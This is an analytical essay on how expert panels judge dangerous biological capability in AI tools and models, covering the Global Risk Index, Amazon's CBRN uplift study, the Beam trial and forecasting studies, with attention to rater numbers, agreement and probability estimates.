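# Expert panels for judging dangerous biological capability: who judges what, how many experts are needed, and how far a small panel can be trusted

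## What expert panels judge in biology, and why the panels are small

Governments, AI developers and research institutes ask panels of specialists to judge whether an AI system could help someone cause biological harm. The panels range from a handful of people to a few dozen. Their judgements lead to decisions about, for example, who may download a piece of software or whether a company must add safeguards before it releases a model.

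*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) describes how one US national laboratory made such a decision about datasets, software and AI design systems that it held for biodefence, many of them developed with academic and industry partners. The laboratory held an ad hoc consultation with biosecurity experts to help decide how risky the material was and who should have access. It knew of no established methodology for such evaluations. It now shares its collection in tiers. It has published some of the datasets and tools in full. Vetted collaborators will get the design systems that contain generative AI. The systems that feed experimental results back into AI models stay on site, where outsiders can use them only under direct supervision.

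Their own proposal would turn this sort of consultation into a score. An assessor places a tool at one of four risk levels, which determines who can have access. Anyone may have the complete model at level 1, while level 4 restricts access to identifiable, legitimate users with a specific project that requires the tool. The rules are one step looser if the developer hosts the tool online and can monitor its use. Two assessors who differ by one level therefore usually disagree about who should get the tool. In such assessments, the tool is called the item, an expert who scores it is a rater, and the panel is everyone the organisers consulted, including people who never scored that particular tool.

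The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, plans similar tiers for its AI platform. Carter and Olsen write in *Biosecurity-by-Design for CEPI’s Pandemic Preparedness Engine* that there are no established best practices for biosecurity in biological AI tools.

### Four kinds of judgement

The experts look for dual-use capabilities, which are abilities of a tool or model that serve legitimate biology but could also help cause harm. Carter and Butchello's example is software that guides vaccine development by predicting how deadly an emerging virus is or how readily it spreads among people. Someone could use the same predictions to help design a harmful variant. Both uses rely on the same ability, so there is no separate dangerous part to remove. An assessor has to judge how much the ability would help, whom it would help, and whether that person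 could act on it.

Experts give their judgments in one of four forms. The simplest is a score for a biological tool, which is an AI system trained on biological data for a specialised task such as protein design. The best-known scoring exercise is the Global Risk Index, in which the think tanks RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) rated 57 of these tools, according to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*.

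With general-purpose language models, organisers have more often asked experts to grade plans, which some people draft with the model's help and others draft without it. The gap between the two sets of grades is a measure of uplift, which is how much more a person can do with an AI model than with other available means.

The third form is a danger threshold, the point at which a developer has undertaken to add safeguards. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the companies' wording. Anthropic's lower threshold, as of April 2026, was a model that could "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds; OpenAI's was "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices. Somebody has to decide what counts as significant or meaningful, and Anthropic has written that it is "hard to be confident" whether a model passes. Outside experts have had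 some say in where to set such thresholds. About 25 of them attended a workshop in Paris alongside the 2025 AI Action Summit and spent one of its three sessions on risk thresholds and mitigations, as described in RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures*.

Finally, some panels judge a probability. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimated that a specified boost to the abilities of science graduates might raise the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.15% to 1.0%. Six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters (people with a record of unusually good predictions) reviewed the estimate. Their medians were similar, and all the forecasts were highly uncertain.

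### CLTR's case for asking experts first

The obvious alternative is to test the system itself. Chatbot developers do this mainly through automated evaluations, which run a fixed set of questions with no human in the conversation, and red teaming, in which people try to draw harmful information out of the model. Smith, Rose and two colleagues at CLTR argue in *Why we recommend risk assessments over evaluations for AI-enabled biological tools (BTs)* that neither method carries over easily to biological tools.

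They start from the variety among biological tools, which differ in their inputs, their outputs and the skill needed to run them, whereas chatbots all take text and return text. A test written for one kind of biological tool may therefore be useless for another. For example, a test of whether a protein design tool can produce novel toxins does not apply to a tool that assembles genomes, because that tool does not design proteins.

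A government could respond by testing only the riskiest tools, but it would first have to identify them. This is easier for language models, because a few companies build the leading ones and use enormous amounts of computing power to do so. Biological tools come from universities and firms of every size, and some of the best took fairly little computing power to train. (AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 3 × 10²¹ operations.) Choosing tools by how dangerous they are is no easier, because different tools are relevant to different stages of developing a weapon, and Smith and colleagues say it is unclear which stage is the greatest bottleneck. The answer may also depend on the attacker, since a poorly resourced group and a well-resourced one would want help with different things.

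Testing can also create dangerous information. To find out whether a tool can complete a task that a weapons developer would need, an evaluator may have to set up and solve that task, and must then keep the solution secret.

They recommend a risk assessment based on scientific literature and conversations with experts. It costs less per tool, so it can cover many kinds, and it may show which categories deserve red teaming. The red team's findings can then supply material for automated tests. *How the UK Government should address the misuse risk from AI-enabled biological tools*, also by Smith, Rose and colleagues, advises the British government to run such an assessment regularly.

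This seems right as a first pass over dozens of dissimilar tools. Its weak point is the claim about bottlenecks, which also counts against expert scoring. If nobody knows which stage of weapons development is hardest, the experts who score a tool don't know either, but they can still produce a score. A team that tries and fails to design a test at least learns that something is missing. Smith and colleagues expect the assessment itself to improve understanding of the risks, which is plausible where the relevant facts are scattered through the literature and much less so where nobody has them. They also accept that reading and consultation will sometimes not provide enough evidence for a decision, and that direct tests may then be warranted.

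Part of the argument has also become dated. Smith and colleagues stressed that biological tools demand advanced technical skill. Anterola and colleagues point to the Virtual Lab, an AI system that chained several such tools together to design 92 small antibody fragments, which experimenters then validated. If AI systems can operate the tools, a panel has to score each tool together with any AI system that might operate it. RAND describes existing assessments as mostly static and is building an observatory to keep them up to date.

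### Why outcomes seldom settle the matter

Experts who judge computer attacks can check their judgments against databases of software flaws, reports of breaches, and simulated networks on which researchers watch an AI model attempt an intrusion. Anterola and colleagues looked for biological equivalents and found none. Their model of risk multiplies three quantities: how many attacks people attempt in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the harm if it does. For sophisticated biological attacks in the modern era, the number of attempts is effectively zero, nobody has observed an attack from start to finish to measure the chance of success, and the harm is a hypothetical count of casualties. Careful questioning of experts can sharpen the estimates and put ranges around them, but it cannot validate them against attacks that have never happened.

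Experiments can't fill the gap either. Steph Guerra, who heads RAND's work on AI and biology, said in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) that "you can't test biology end to end" because nobody can run a study in which a person builds a weapon. In the same article, Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a non-profit that evaluates models for biological risk, said that even measuring a jump in ability typically takes slow and costly laboratory work.

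Researchers can test parts of a dangerous biological capability. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* describes a randomised trial by the non-profit Active Site, published in February 2026, in which 153 people with minimal experience in biology attempted laboratory tasks relevant to producing a virus. Four of those with AI help completed the core tasks, against five of those with only the internet. An expert who had forecast a large and immediate benefit to novices would have reason to reconsider. But only nine people completed the core tasks, so the trial could have detected only a large difference in completion rates. Because it tested novices using chatbots, it is also little guide to what a trained biologist could do with a specialised tool.

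Evidence of this sort also arrives late. At a roundtable summarised in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), one participant observed that the research shaping policy in 2025 dated from 2024 and used models created in 2022. Other fields also have to make decisions before the evidence is ready, and their usual remedy is expert elicitation, which means consulting experts in a structured way where knowledge is insufficient. *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* describes one version, a seven-step procedure, and calls formal elicitation one of the only options when policy has to come before conclusive evidence.

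### Why the panels stay small

Few people are qualified to judge dangerous biological capability. Carter and Butchello want an assessment to consider how weapons programmes work and where they get stuck, what other resources a user could combine with the tool, and the likely abilities and motives of attackers. They say many developers have no access to people with this knowledge and could not afford the assessment even if they did. The assessor must also understand the tool, and someone who knows protein design well may know little about predicting how a virus interacts with its host.

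Secrecy further limits who can serve on a panel. RAND plans to publish only high-level summaries from its observatory and to keep more detailed assessments for trusted government audiences. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable also wanted protected channels for sensitive results. These precautions are sensible, but they mean an organiser cannot post the material online and invite every virologist to score it.

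Limited money and time also keep panels small. *Opening the research agenda for selection of hot spots for human biomonitoring* describes a Belgian project to choose pollution hot spots for studies of human exposure. The organisers listed "time, money, manpower" among the considerations that governed their choice of experts, even though the project had no need for secrecy. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* presents a set of 542 prompts for checking whether chatbots refuse the right requests, which 15 PhD-level experts wrote and then approved by consensus over three rounds. If each expert had spent five minutes on every prompt in every round, the work would have taken each of them about 135 hours, or more than three working weeks. A biological tool with its accompanying papers surely takes longer to assess than a prompt.

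Larger groups do meet. The Federation of American Scientists brought together more than 50 experts for its roundtable, but they came for a day of discussion, which is much less work than carefully scoring every item on a list.

### Agreement, reliability and accuracy

Suppose three estate agents value a house at 300,000, 305,000 and 310,000. They agree closely, but their valuations may not be reliable or accurate. Reliability is how far scores would repeat if other experts of the same kind had given them, so here it depends on whether three other agents from the same town would also land near 305,000. The first three may have trained in the same office or compared notes, in which case their agreement is weak evidence of what the next three would do. Accuracy is how close a judgement comes to the truth, which in this case can be checked only when a buyer pays for the house.

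A panel can do well on any one of the three and badly on another. Agents who say 240,000, 300,000 and 375,000 disagree, yet the average of thirty such agents might hardly move from one group of thirty to the next. Whether adding agents makes the average more accurate depends on the kind of error. Errors that differ from agent to agent, as when one dislikes the kitchen and another arrives in a good mood, are random error, and they tend to cancel as more agents join the average. An error that leans in one direction is bias. If every agent is working from last year's prices and the market has since fallen, all the valuations will be too high, and asking a hundred more agents who share that error would not help.

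Biological panels mostly make estimates that are never checked against a real outcome. Agreement is then the easiest of the three to report, and readers can easily mistake it for the other two. GovAI's eleven reviewers arrived at medians similar to the author's, but they were reviewing the author's report, so their estimates were not independent of it. Consensus approval, as in SecureBio's project, shows where a group ended up but not how far apart its members began.

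The choice of experts may affect a panel's conclusions. *Policy relevant Results from an Expert Elicitation on the Human Health Risks*, which reports an elicitation on two flame retardants, says the combination and type of experts "most certainly" affected the outcome. This is the organisers' opinion, since they did not run a second panel for comparison, but they had little reason to volunteer it. Their experts also missed having an "out of my expertise" option separate from "very low confidence".

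The size of a panel is a poor guide to how far a given score can be trusted, because the panel is often much larger than the number of people who judged each item. If a panel of 40 experts has 100 tools to score and each expert has time for five, the panel produces 200 scores, or two per tool. The report can truthfully mention 40 experts even though each tool's score depends on two people's opinions. Recruiting more experts lets the panel cover more tools or more fields, but it makes a given tool's score more stable only if some of the new experts rate that tool.

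In real projects, too, only part of the panel judges each item. The Belgian project drew on 19 experts: five in environment and health, seven in policy and seven in social science. Each judged the hot spots only from their own field, so at most seven of the 19 judged any one aspect. SecureBio's virology test has 322 questions. Three dozen leading experts each answered only a portion of them, and their average score became the human baseline for AI models.

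## How panels have scored biological AI tools and misuse plans

In 2025 the Global Risk Index sorted its 57 biological tools into three grades. RAND puts 13 in "Red" (high concern), 15 in "Amber" (should be followed up case by case), and 29 in a third grade that needed no immediate action. RAND's public summaries omit who gave the grades, which is the first thing an outsider would need to know to judge how far to trust a Red.

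### From 1,131 tools to 57 grades

Sana Zakaria's *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (2026), a set of slides from RAND Europe, outlines a method for scoring these tools. The organisers identified 1,131 tools: 890 from a literature search, 196 from expert suggestions and 45 from a targeted search. They used eight categories, including protein engineering, viral vector design and immune system modelling. They judged that 367 of the tools might have frontier capabilities and picked 57 of those, aiming for a spread of tasks, architectures and misuse-relevant capabilities. They assessed what each of the 57 could contribute to misuse and how mature and available it was, then combined the results into a composite score.

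The organisers chose the 57 for variety, which tends to pick up unusual capabilities, including some worrying ones. The share rated Red (23%) is therefore not an estimate for the 367, let alone for all 1,131.

Zakaria also reports that over 60% of the Red tools are open source. This is partly because availability counts towards a tool's grade, so a tool that anyone can download is more likely to be graded Red than an equally capable one with restricted access. That is reasonable in an index meant to direct attention, but it means readers can't conclude from the 60% figure that dangerous capabilities are concentrated in open tools.

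Neither RAND's project page nor Zakaria's slides give the size of the panel, the number of raters per tool, how tools were assigned to raters, whether raters were blinded, or what happened when they disagreed. The slides mention experts only as a source of tools to consider. A reader of these summaries alone can't tell whether a Red grade is one analyst's opinion or the average of ten. The most likely place for these details is the full methods report of September 2025, by Toby Webster and five colleagues. *BioTIER* (2026), the paper on SecureBio's refusal test, lists that report among its references.

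An outsider can't re-score the tools either. Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues (2026) note in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* that the Index does not name its 57 finalists, which they interpret as a deliberate precaution. Their paper came out of a hackathon and is weak evidence, but it shows the practical effect of withholding the names. They wanted to map the laws that apply to protein engineering tools, the category with the most tools marked for immediate action. Without the list, they built a substitute from databases kept by the research group Epoch AI, which list some influential protein models under another heading and omit others.

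The precaution is understandable­, but it means that nobody outside the project can score the same tools and see whether the grades repeat.

RAND could get round this by having a second group score the 57 in confidence and publishing only how often the two groups agreed.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) repeats the grades, citing a study in which 23% of the highest-performing tools had high misuse potential and 61.5% of those were fully open source. The percentages match 13 of 57 and 8 of 13. With only 13 tools, the decimal place in 61.5% is misleading. If a second panel had moved one open Red tool down to Amber, the open share would be 7 of 12, or 58%. If it had moved a closed one instead, the share would be 8 of 12, or 67%.

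### RAND's plans for the Index

In RAND's planned observatory, automated web searches will look for new tools, and a specialised language model will read their technical descriptions, make a first estimate of risk and help decide which ones experts should review. This would save much expert time, but a tool the model wrongly passes over may never reach an expert, and nobody would notice the mistake. Experts could check for such mistakes with little extra work by scoring a random sample of the tools the model had set aside.

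RAND also plans a calculator that will estimate a tool's risk from the characteristics and release plans its developers enter. RAND describes it as a calibrated self-assessment, not a safety certificate. The caveat is needed because the tool's only rater has an interest in the answer and often has no biosecurity expert to consult.

RAND followed with a narrower scoring tool in February 2026. According to its title, as cited in *BioTIER*, the tool assesses the risks of using AI to modify selected capabilities of viruses.

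### Amazon's study: two technical raters per plan

Much more is public about how misuse plans are graded. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, describe a study Amazon ran with the firm Nemesys Insights on a language model it had not yet released. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) They report 527 participants, although the group sizes in their results add up to 531. Participants had a little training in the relevant science, or none in the nuclear case, and each wrote a plan for a scenario the organisers had set in advance.

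In the biological part, 45 people each wrote a plan using ordinary internet search and revised it on a second day with the model's help. Another 45 had only internet search, and 49 had the model from the start. That makes 184 biological plans, counting originals and revisions separately.

Twelve technical experts in biology were available to score the biological plans. Each needed a PhD in the field, substantial progress towards one, or specific weapons expertise. Thirty-two operational experts, who knew about terrorist tactics or had long careers in the military, intelligence or police, covered all four domains. The whole panel had 67 people, but only two technical and two operational experts rated each plan, and they worked independently.

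The technical raters scored five stages of each biological plan. They rated each stage's accuracy and completeness on separate 11-point scales and estimated the probability that the stage would succeed. They then estimated the chance that the whole plan would deliver the weapon and the chance that it would cause mass casualties, which the study defined as 100 or more.

The raters were told to judge each stage as if every earlier one had worked. Otherwise, a rater who spotted a fatal error early on might have given low marks to every later stage, while one who missed the error scored those stages normally. Raters were also told to excuse brief notes where the writer could clearly have said more, because participants had limited time.

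Each of the 184 plans received two technical ratings, for a total of 368, or about 31 for each of the 12 technical experts. Experts gave 17 numbers per plan, so each produced over 500 numbers. The 32 operational experts covered 709 plans across all four domains and rated even more, about 44 each. These figures are minimums because some plans got extra raters.

The raters did not know whether a participant had used the model. Facilitators first removed giveaways from the plans, such as mentions of the language model's advice. Gupta and colleagues report no test of whether raters could guess anyway. All the revisions used the model, so a rater who saw both versions of a plan and knew the study's design could tell which was which. Giving the two versions to different raters avoids that problem, but then some of the apparent change between versions comes from differences between raters. Gupta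 and colleagues do not explain which option the organisers chose, or how they divided the plans among the 12 experts.

### How the study handled disagreement

An extra rater joined when two raters differed by at least 3 points on an 11-point scale or by at least 30 percentage points on a probability. Gupta and colleagues call this person an adjudicator, but they averaged all the ratings rather than letting the adjudicator decide between the first two. If the first two raters gave a plan 2 and 8 and the adjudicator also gave it 8, the plan would score 6 rather than 8.

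How often this happened is unknown. If two raters' marks each scatter around the same value with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, they will differ by three or more points about a quarter of the time. Both raters gave each plan ten marks on an 11-point scale, so if a single large gap was enough to call in a third rater, most plans may have had one. In the extreme case, with a third technical rater on every biological plan, the load would rise from 31 to 46 plans per expert.

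The rule for probabilities has a more serious weakness, which is that it can miss important disagreements about rare events. It calls for a third opinion when two estimates differ by 30 points. The biological raters' average estimate of the probability of mass casualties was 2.6%, and the study's threshold for concern was 4%. Two raters could put the same plan at 1% and 25%, on opposite sides of that threshold, without triggering a third opinion. A 30-point gap is sensible for estimates near the middle of the scale, but for rare events, a rule based on the ratio between the two estimates would have caught more of the disagreements that mattered.

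Gupta and colleagues report no agreement coefficient in the main text or the appendices. They must have had the data for one, since at least two people scored every plan on every measure. A count of the plans that needed an adjudicator would also have helped, and would have taken one line to report.

### Comparing groups and estimating probabilities

Two raters per plan may have been enough for the study's main purpose of comparing groups. Each average covered dozens of plans, so much of the random error would have cancelled. A consistently harsh rater also distorts a comparison little if they scored plans from every group in similar proportions. But if harsh raters scored most of the model-assisted plans, they could have hidden a real benefit, so the missing rule for assigning raters to plans matters.

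An improvement counted as material uplift only if it was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, covered at least 10% of the scale, and appeared both in plans written with the model from the start and in revised plans. The biological plans did not meet this test on any measure. Only the radiological plans did, and Amazon responded by changing the model's training and content filter before release.

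This is decent evidence that the model gave beginners no large advantage in writing biological plans. It doesn't rule out a smaller advantage, or an advantage at only one of the two tasks.

Other parts of the study relied on the absolute level of the raters' scores, so a harsh or lenient panel would directly change the result. The technical experts judged whether the model's instructions matched those of an experienced teacher with a PhD. They rated 19% of the model-assisted biological plans at that level or above, compared with 69% of the chemical ones. Biology exceeded the 10% threshold, but by less than any other domain.

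Technical and operational experts both estimated the chance that the same plans would cause mass casualties, and this was where they disagreed most. For model-assisted biological plans, the technical experts' average was 2.6% and the operational experts' was 19.6%, almost five times the 4% threshold. Biology stayed under the threshold because the study's rule was to use the lower figure. For the chance of delivering the weapon, the two averages were 7% and 25%, and the threshold was 26%.

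Taking the lower figure lets the more sceptical group decide. One argument for this is that a plan needs both working science and a perpetrator who doesn't get caught, so an expert who sees a fatal flaw on either side has a reason to overrule the other. But each added group of experts can make a finding of danger harder to reach, since another average can lower the minimum but never raise it. An organiser more worried about missing a danger than about a false alarm would want a different rule.

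On average, operational experts put the chance of mass casualties at 19% for chemical plans, 20% for biological plans and 21% for radiological plans, while technical experts put it at 11%, 2.6% and 21%. The operational experts hardly distinguished between the domains, perhaps because they could not judge the science and assumed that it would mostly work. This may explain the gap between the two groups on biological plans. Nearly all of the contrast between biology and radiology came from the technical experts, who were different people in each domain, so some of that contrast may reflect differences between the experts rather than the plans.

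The threshold was also a judgement, which Gupta and colleagues based on a database of 89 past biological plots in which someone apparently intended to release an agent. None of the plots caused 100 casualties. Four caused ten or more, and the study used that proportion, about 4%, as a reasonable upper bound. Comparing the panel's average of 2.6% with the 4% threshold is therefore less precise than it looks, because the average is the opinion of 12 people and the threshold is a stand-in for an outcome that none of the 89 plots produced.

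### The Beam trial: a single grader

Nemesys Insights also designed the scoring for a much smaller trial, in Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The trial tested whether Beam, Reflection AI's first open-weight model (one whose files anyone can download and run), would help a novice more than Kimi K3, an open-weight model already available. Reflection AI recruited 20 people without a scientific education and gave ten of them Beam and the other ten Kimi K3, using aliases for the models so that participants didn't know which they had. They had five hours to write a laboratory plan involving a dangerous virus, with only the model to help them.

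Amazon's raters had estimated accuracy and probabilities separately for each plan. In the Beam trial, experts did most of the judging before anyone had written a plan. Two outside specialists in the virus worked with Nemesys staff to list 14 things a sound plan should contain and give each a pass-or-fail criterion and a weight. These made up 80% of the final score, and the other 20% depended on how far a plan got through the stages in order. One subject-matter expert then applied the scoring sheet to each plan.

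A pass or fail criterion leaves a grader less room for personal judgment than a scale from 0 to 100%, so using a single grader is more defensible here than it would have been in Amazon's study. However, any mistake in the sheet affects every plan in the same way. If the specialists gave too much weight to an easy step, adding graders would not correct the error. The sheet's writers also deliberately left out several key items so that the sheet would not itself be a hazard.

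Seventeen of the 20 participants scored zero. The average was 6.6 with Kimi K3 and 0.4 with Beam, but one Kimi user scored 56, about 85% of that group's total. The other nine Kimi users averaged about 1.1. Reflection AI acknowledges the outlier, says the study is not statistically significant and describes the result as a slight advantage for Beam in relative safety.

Even that is generous, because the difference between the groups depends almost entirely on one expert's reading of one plan, which scored 56. Reflection AI reports no second grading of that plan and doesn't say whether the grader knew which model each participant had used. Having a second expert grade 20 plans would not have been expensive, and re-grading only that one would have cost even less. The plan is arguably the most interesting result in the trial, because either a person with no scientific training got a long way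 in five hours or the grader was too lenient, and those two possibilities call for very different responses.

Reflection AI also concludes that neither model offers material uplift to novices. The trial had no group working without an AI model, so it could not measure uplift over other available means. It does support the finding that most participants without a scientific background made no progress with either model in an afternoon, as judged by this sheet.

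Elsewhere in the same report, Reflection AI used three language models to grade AI systems' free-form answers to advanced biology questions. Each model compared the answer with an expert-written key, and Reflection AI took the majority verdict. The human participants' plans were each graded by only one expert. Three language models may well share mistakes, so they are not necessarily better than one good expert. But a split vote at least shows that an answer was hard to grade, which a single expert's mark cannot show.

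### RAND's 2024 study, and what later summaries leave out

Researchers have graded plans in this field since at least 2024, when RAND published its red-team study, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*. RAND concluded that the language models of the time did not measurably change the risk of such an attack. According to Gupta and colleagues, the study randomly assigned 15 teams to use either the internet alone or the internet and a language model, and found no significant difference in how viable their plans were (p = 0.64). A difference at least that large would turn up about 64% of the time even if the models had no effect. The models dated from the summer of 2023, so the result has little bearing on current ones.

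Each grade also matters more when a study has fewer teams. If a rater misjudges one plan by three points, the average shifts by 0.43 points in a group of seven plans, but by only 0.07 in a group of 45, the size used in Amazon's biological study. A study with few plans therefore needs more raters for each one, though small studies tend to have small budgets for both plans and raters.

Gupta and colleagues compare their work with ten earlier studies in a table of sample sizes, designs, statistical methods and findings. Sample size generally means the number of participants, and no column shows how many experts graded each item. This omission matters most for the studies that were not laboratory trials, since grading in the trials rested partly on experimental results. It is consistent with a finding they cite from the creators of the STREAM reporting standard, that no AI developer's model report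 met all of the standard's criteria. The entry for Amazon's own 2025 assessment of an earlier model, Nova Premier, does include the number of experts, three, who scored the answers to 120 prompts.

The table below shows the size of each panel and the number of people who judged each item. The loads are minimums calculated from the published totals.

| Assessment | Items scored | Experts who scored them | Raters per item | Items per rater |
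|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Risk Index | 57 tools | Not in the public summaries | Not in the public summaries | Unknown |
| Gupta and colleagues, technical scores for biology | 184 plans | 12 | 2, or more after a large disagreement | About 31 |
| Gupta and colleagues, operational scores for all domains | 709 plans | 32 | 2, or more after a large disagreement | About 44 |
| Amazon's 2025 assessment of Nova Premier | Answers to 120 prompts | 3 | Between 1 and 3 | At least 40 on average |
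| Reflection AI's Beam trial | 20 plans | 1, using a sheet that two outside specialists helped write | 1 | 20 |

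## How panels have estimated biological risk in probabilities

Amazon's raters estimated a few probabilities alongside their marks. Other panels have estimated only probabilities, usually of an attack or an epidemic within a stated period. A probability is harder to give than a rating from 1 to 5, but it has a definite meaning, so outsiders can compare the answers, look for contradictions and occasionally find out who was right.

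### What ratings leave vague

In *Improving governance in the age of synthetic biology*, Sabra, Frieß and colleagues (2026) report a Delphi study (repeated anonymous rounds of judgement with feedback between rounds) of 13 experts. The experts answered on Likert scales, which offer ordered answers such as "unlikely" and "very unlikely". The researchers looked for a "tendential consensus", a shared view that falls short of unanimity, and found consistent priorities among biological threats. But two experts who both tick "unlikely" may have very different probabilities in mind, perhaps 1 in 20 and 1 in 10,000, and this kind of survey would count them as agreeing.

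Defining words like "remote" as numerical ranges only partly helps. GovAI cites a 2024 assessment by CLTR that gave novices a "remote" chance of success, defined as 0–5%. GovAI's own model assumes that about 1% of science graduates could make a virus of the relevant kind, and about 0.1% of people without such a degree. Both figures fall within the "remote" range, but the model multiplies them by tens or hundreds of millions of people, so a tenfold difference within that range greatly changes the result.

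Estimates can differ even more widely. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies prediction, ran a tournament for 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. According to *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, the biorisk experts' median estimate for human extinction from an engineered pathogen was 1%, and the superforecasters' was 0.01%. Most people would call both "very unlikely", but the hundredfold difference would matter to a government deciding how much to spend on prevention.

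Probabilities can also contradict one another in ways that ratings can't. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) gives the example of a forecaster who puts a 5% chance on a pandemic by 2100 and the same chance on a pandemic causing human extinction by then. Together, these answers imply that any pandemic in that period would kill everyone. An organiser who spots this can ask the forecaster which number to change.

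Few people intuitively grasp very small probabilities. GovAI gave its reviewers a list of comparisons: about 1 in 140 people worldwide is a millionaire, about 1 in 15,000 Americans is a Harvard student, and lightning strikes about 1 person in a million each year. The list seems sensible and easy to provide, although GovAI did not test whether it improved the answers.

### Checking a forecast of a rare event

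In December 2008 a commission set up by the US Congress predicted that terrorists would "more likely than not" use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere in the world by the end of 2013. *The bioscience revolution & the biological weapons threat* says the commission's report arguably did not substantiate this prediction. The forecast looks poor, since no terrorist killed large numbers of people with a nuclear or biological weapon in those years. But it isn't clearly refuted, because "more likely than not" allows a 49% chance of being wrong. Whether it came true also depends on the definition of a weapon of mass destruction. US federal law includes bombs, and prosecutors charged one of the 2013 Boston Marathon bombers with using such a weapon.

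Small probabilities are almost impossible to check directly. Suppose one expert puts the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3% and another puts it at 3%. The first estimate implies a 97% chance of ten years without an epidemic, and the second implies a 74% chance. Ten years without an epidemic would therefore favour the first estimate by only about 1.3 to 1. In practice, the useful tests are the same experts' forecasts of intermediate events, such as an AI model's score on an examination or the result of a laboratory trial.

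### Median and mean

Suppose five experts estimate the yearly chance of an epidemic at 0.001%, 0.1%, 0.3%, 1% and 10%. The median is the middle answer, 0.3%. The mean is 2.3%, more than seven times as high, and 88% of it comes from the expert who said 10%. If that expert had said 1% instead, the mean would be 0.5% and the median would not change.

A decision-maker who thinks each of the five experts is equally likely to be right should use the mean, which puts the chance of an epidemic at 2.3%, and plan for the number of deaths that this implies. The median would be the same even if the most worried expert had said 90%. But in a panel of five, the mean is largely that expert's opinion, so it is only as good as the organiser's reasons for trusting that expert as much as the others.

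Some organisers use the geometric mean, which averages the estimates' logarithms and here gives 0.2%. This reduces the influence of the highest answer but increases that of the lowest. If the least worried expert had said 1 in 100 million rather than 1 in 100,000, the geometric mean would have fallen to 0.05%. It would be odd for a government to worry less because of that change, since the expert isn't worried in either case.

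### The 2015 Delphi study

For *Assessing the Bioweapons Threat*, Boddie, Watson and colleagues (2015) asked 59 US experts about biological weapons. The experts came from fields including biology, public health, counterterrorism and non-proliferation, and answered anonymously in two rounds with feedback in between. *Assessing the Biological Threat* (Boddie, 2015), a set of slides for a meeting of states party to the Biological Weapons Convention, describes large disagreement about the threat.

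Boddie asked the experts how likely intelligence agencies were to give a usable warning before an attack. The charted answers range from 5% to 75%. An official who believed the lower figure would put money into vaccines and hospitals, while one who believed the higher figure might spend it on intelligence. The experts did agree on some comparisons. They thought states were significantly less likely to use biological weapons than terrorists and other non-state groups, and they ranked religious extremists as the most likely users, though not by a significant margin. Boddie also asked whether there was a "red line" that research on biological threats should not cross. Of the 59 experts, 51 said there was, but few defined it.

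Eurasia Review's *Experts Disagree Over Bioweapons Threat* reports that participants trained as biological scientists often saw bioweapons use as less likely than the others did, and that those over 50 thought an attack more likely than younger experts did. A panel of mostly young biologists would probably have given lower estimates. Feedback between rounds doesn't correct for this selection effect, because it includes only the opinions of the people invited.

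The experts also estimated the chance of a large-scale biological attack within ten years. That period has ended and no such attack is known, which counts heavily against an estimate of 90% but is little help in judging whether 1% was better than 5%.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* considers AI's effect on biological risk and summarises the largest study of its kind. The institute recruited 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters, and asked them for the probability that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%.

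The institute then asked participants to suppose that AI had reached each of 13 levels of capability. The experts' median estimate rose to 1.5% when they supposed that AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, SecureBio's set of questions about troubleshooting experiments. Some of the other capabilities had effects of similar size, and the generalists' results were similar.

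The medians alone don't show that the typical expert thought the capability would make an epidemic five times as likely. For example, the median would rise from 0.3% to 1.5% if one expert multiplied their estimate by 200, from 0.01% to 2%, another raised theirs by a third, from 0.3% to 0.4%, and the last stayed at 1.5%.

The institute's summary charts the experts' medians with 95% confidence intervals, which indicate how far the median might have moved if the institute had recruited other experts of the same kind. The intervals shrink as a panel grows, however much its members disagree, so they don't measure the range of opinion. Parry, Williams and colleagues later surveyed 77 people for the same institute, and their paper, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, gives a better indication of that range. The median was again 0.3%, but a quarter of respondents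 said 0.005% or less and a quarter said 1% or more, a 200-fold gap.

Of the 46 experts in the 2025 study, 27 reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, which leaves about 11 with expertise only in biosecurity and 8 only in laboratory biology. The institute's summary combines all three groups. The two specialist groups were so small, and opinions varied so much, that a comparison between them would have detected only a very large difference.

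### How the forecasts turned out

Most participants did not expect AI to match the top team on the virology test until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. The institute thought AI had probably also met a second condition, strong performance on long-form questions about biological threats.

This was a serious error on a question close to the participants' own expertise. But their 1.5% estimate depended on what a high test score would mean in practice, which can't be determined from the score alone, so the error doesn't show that they had underestimated the risk of an epidemic.

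In the second test, Parry and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results of the Active Site trial, in which novices attempted laboratory tasks with or without AI. The table shows their median forecasts of how many participants would complete all three core tasks.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
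| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

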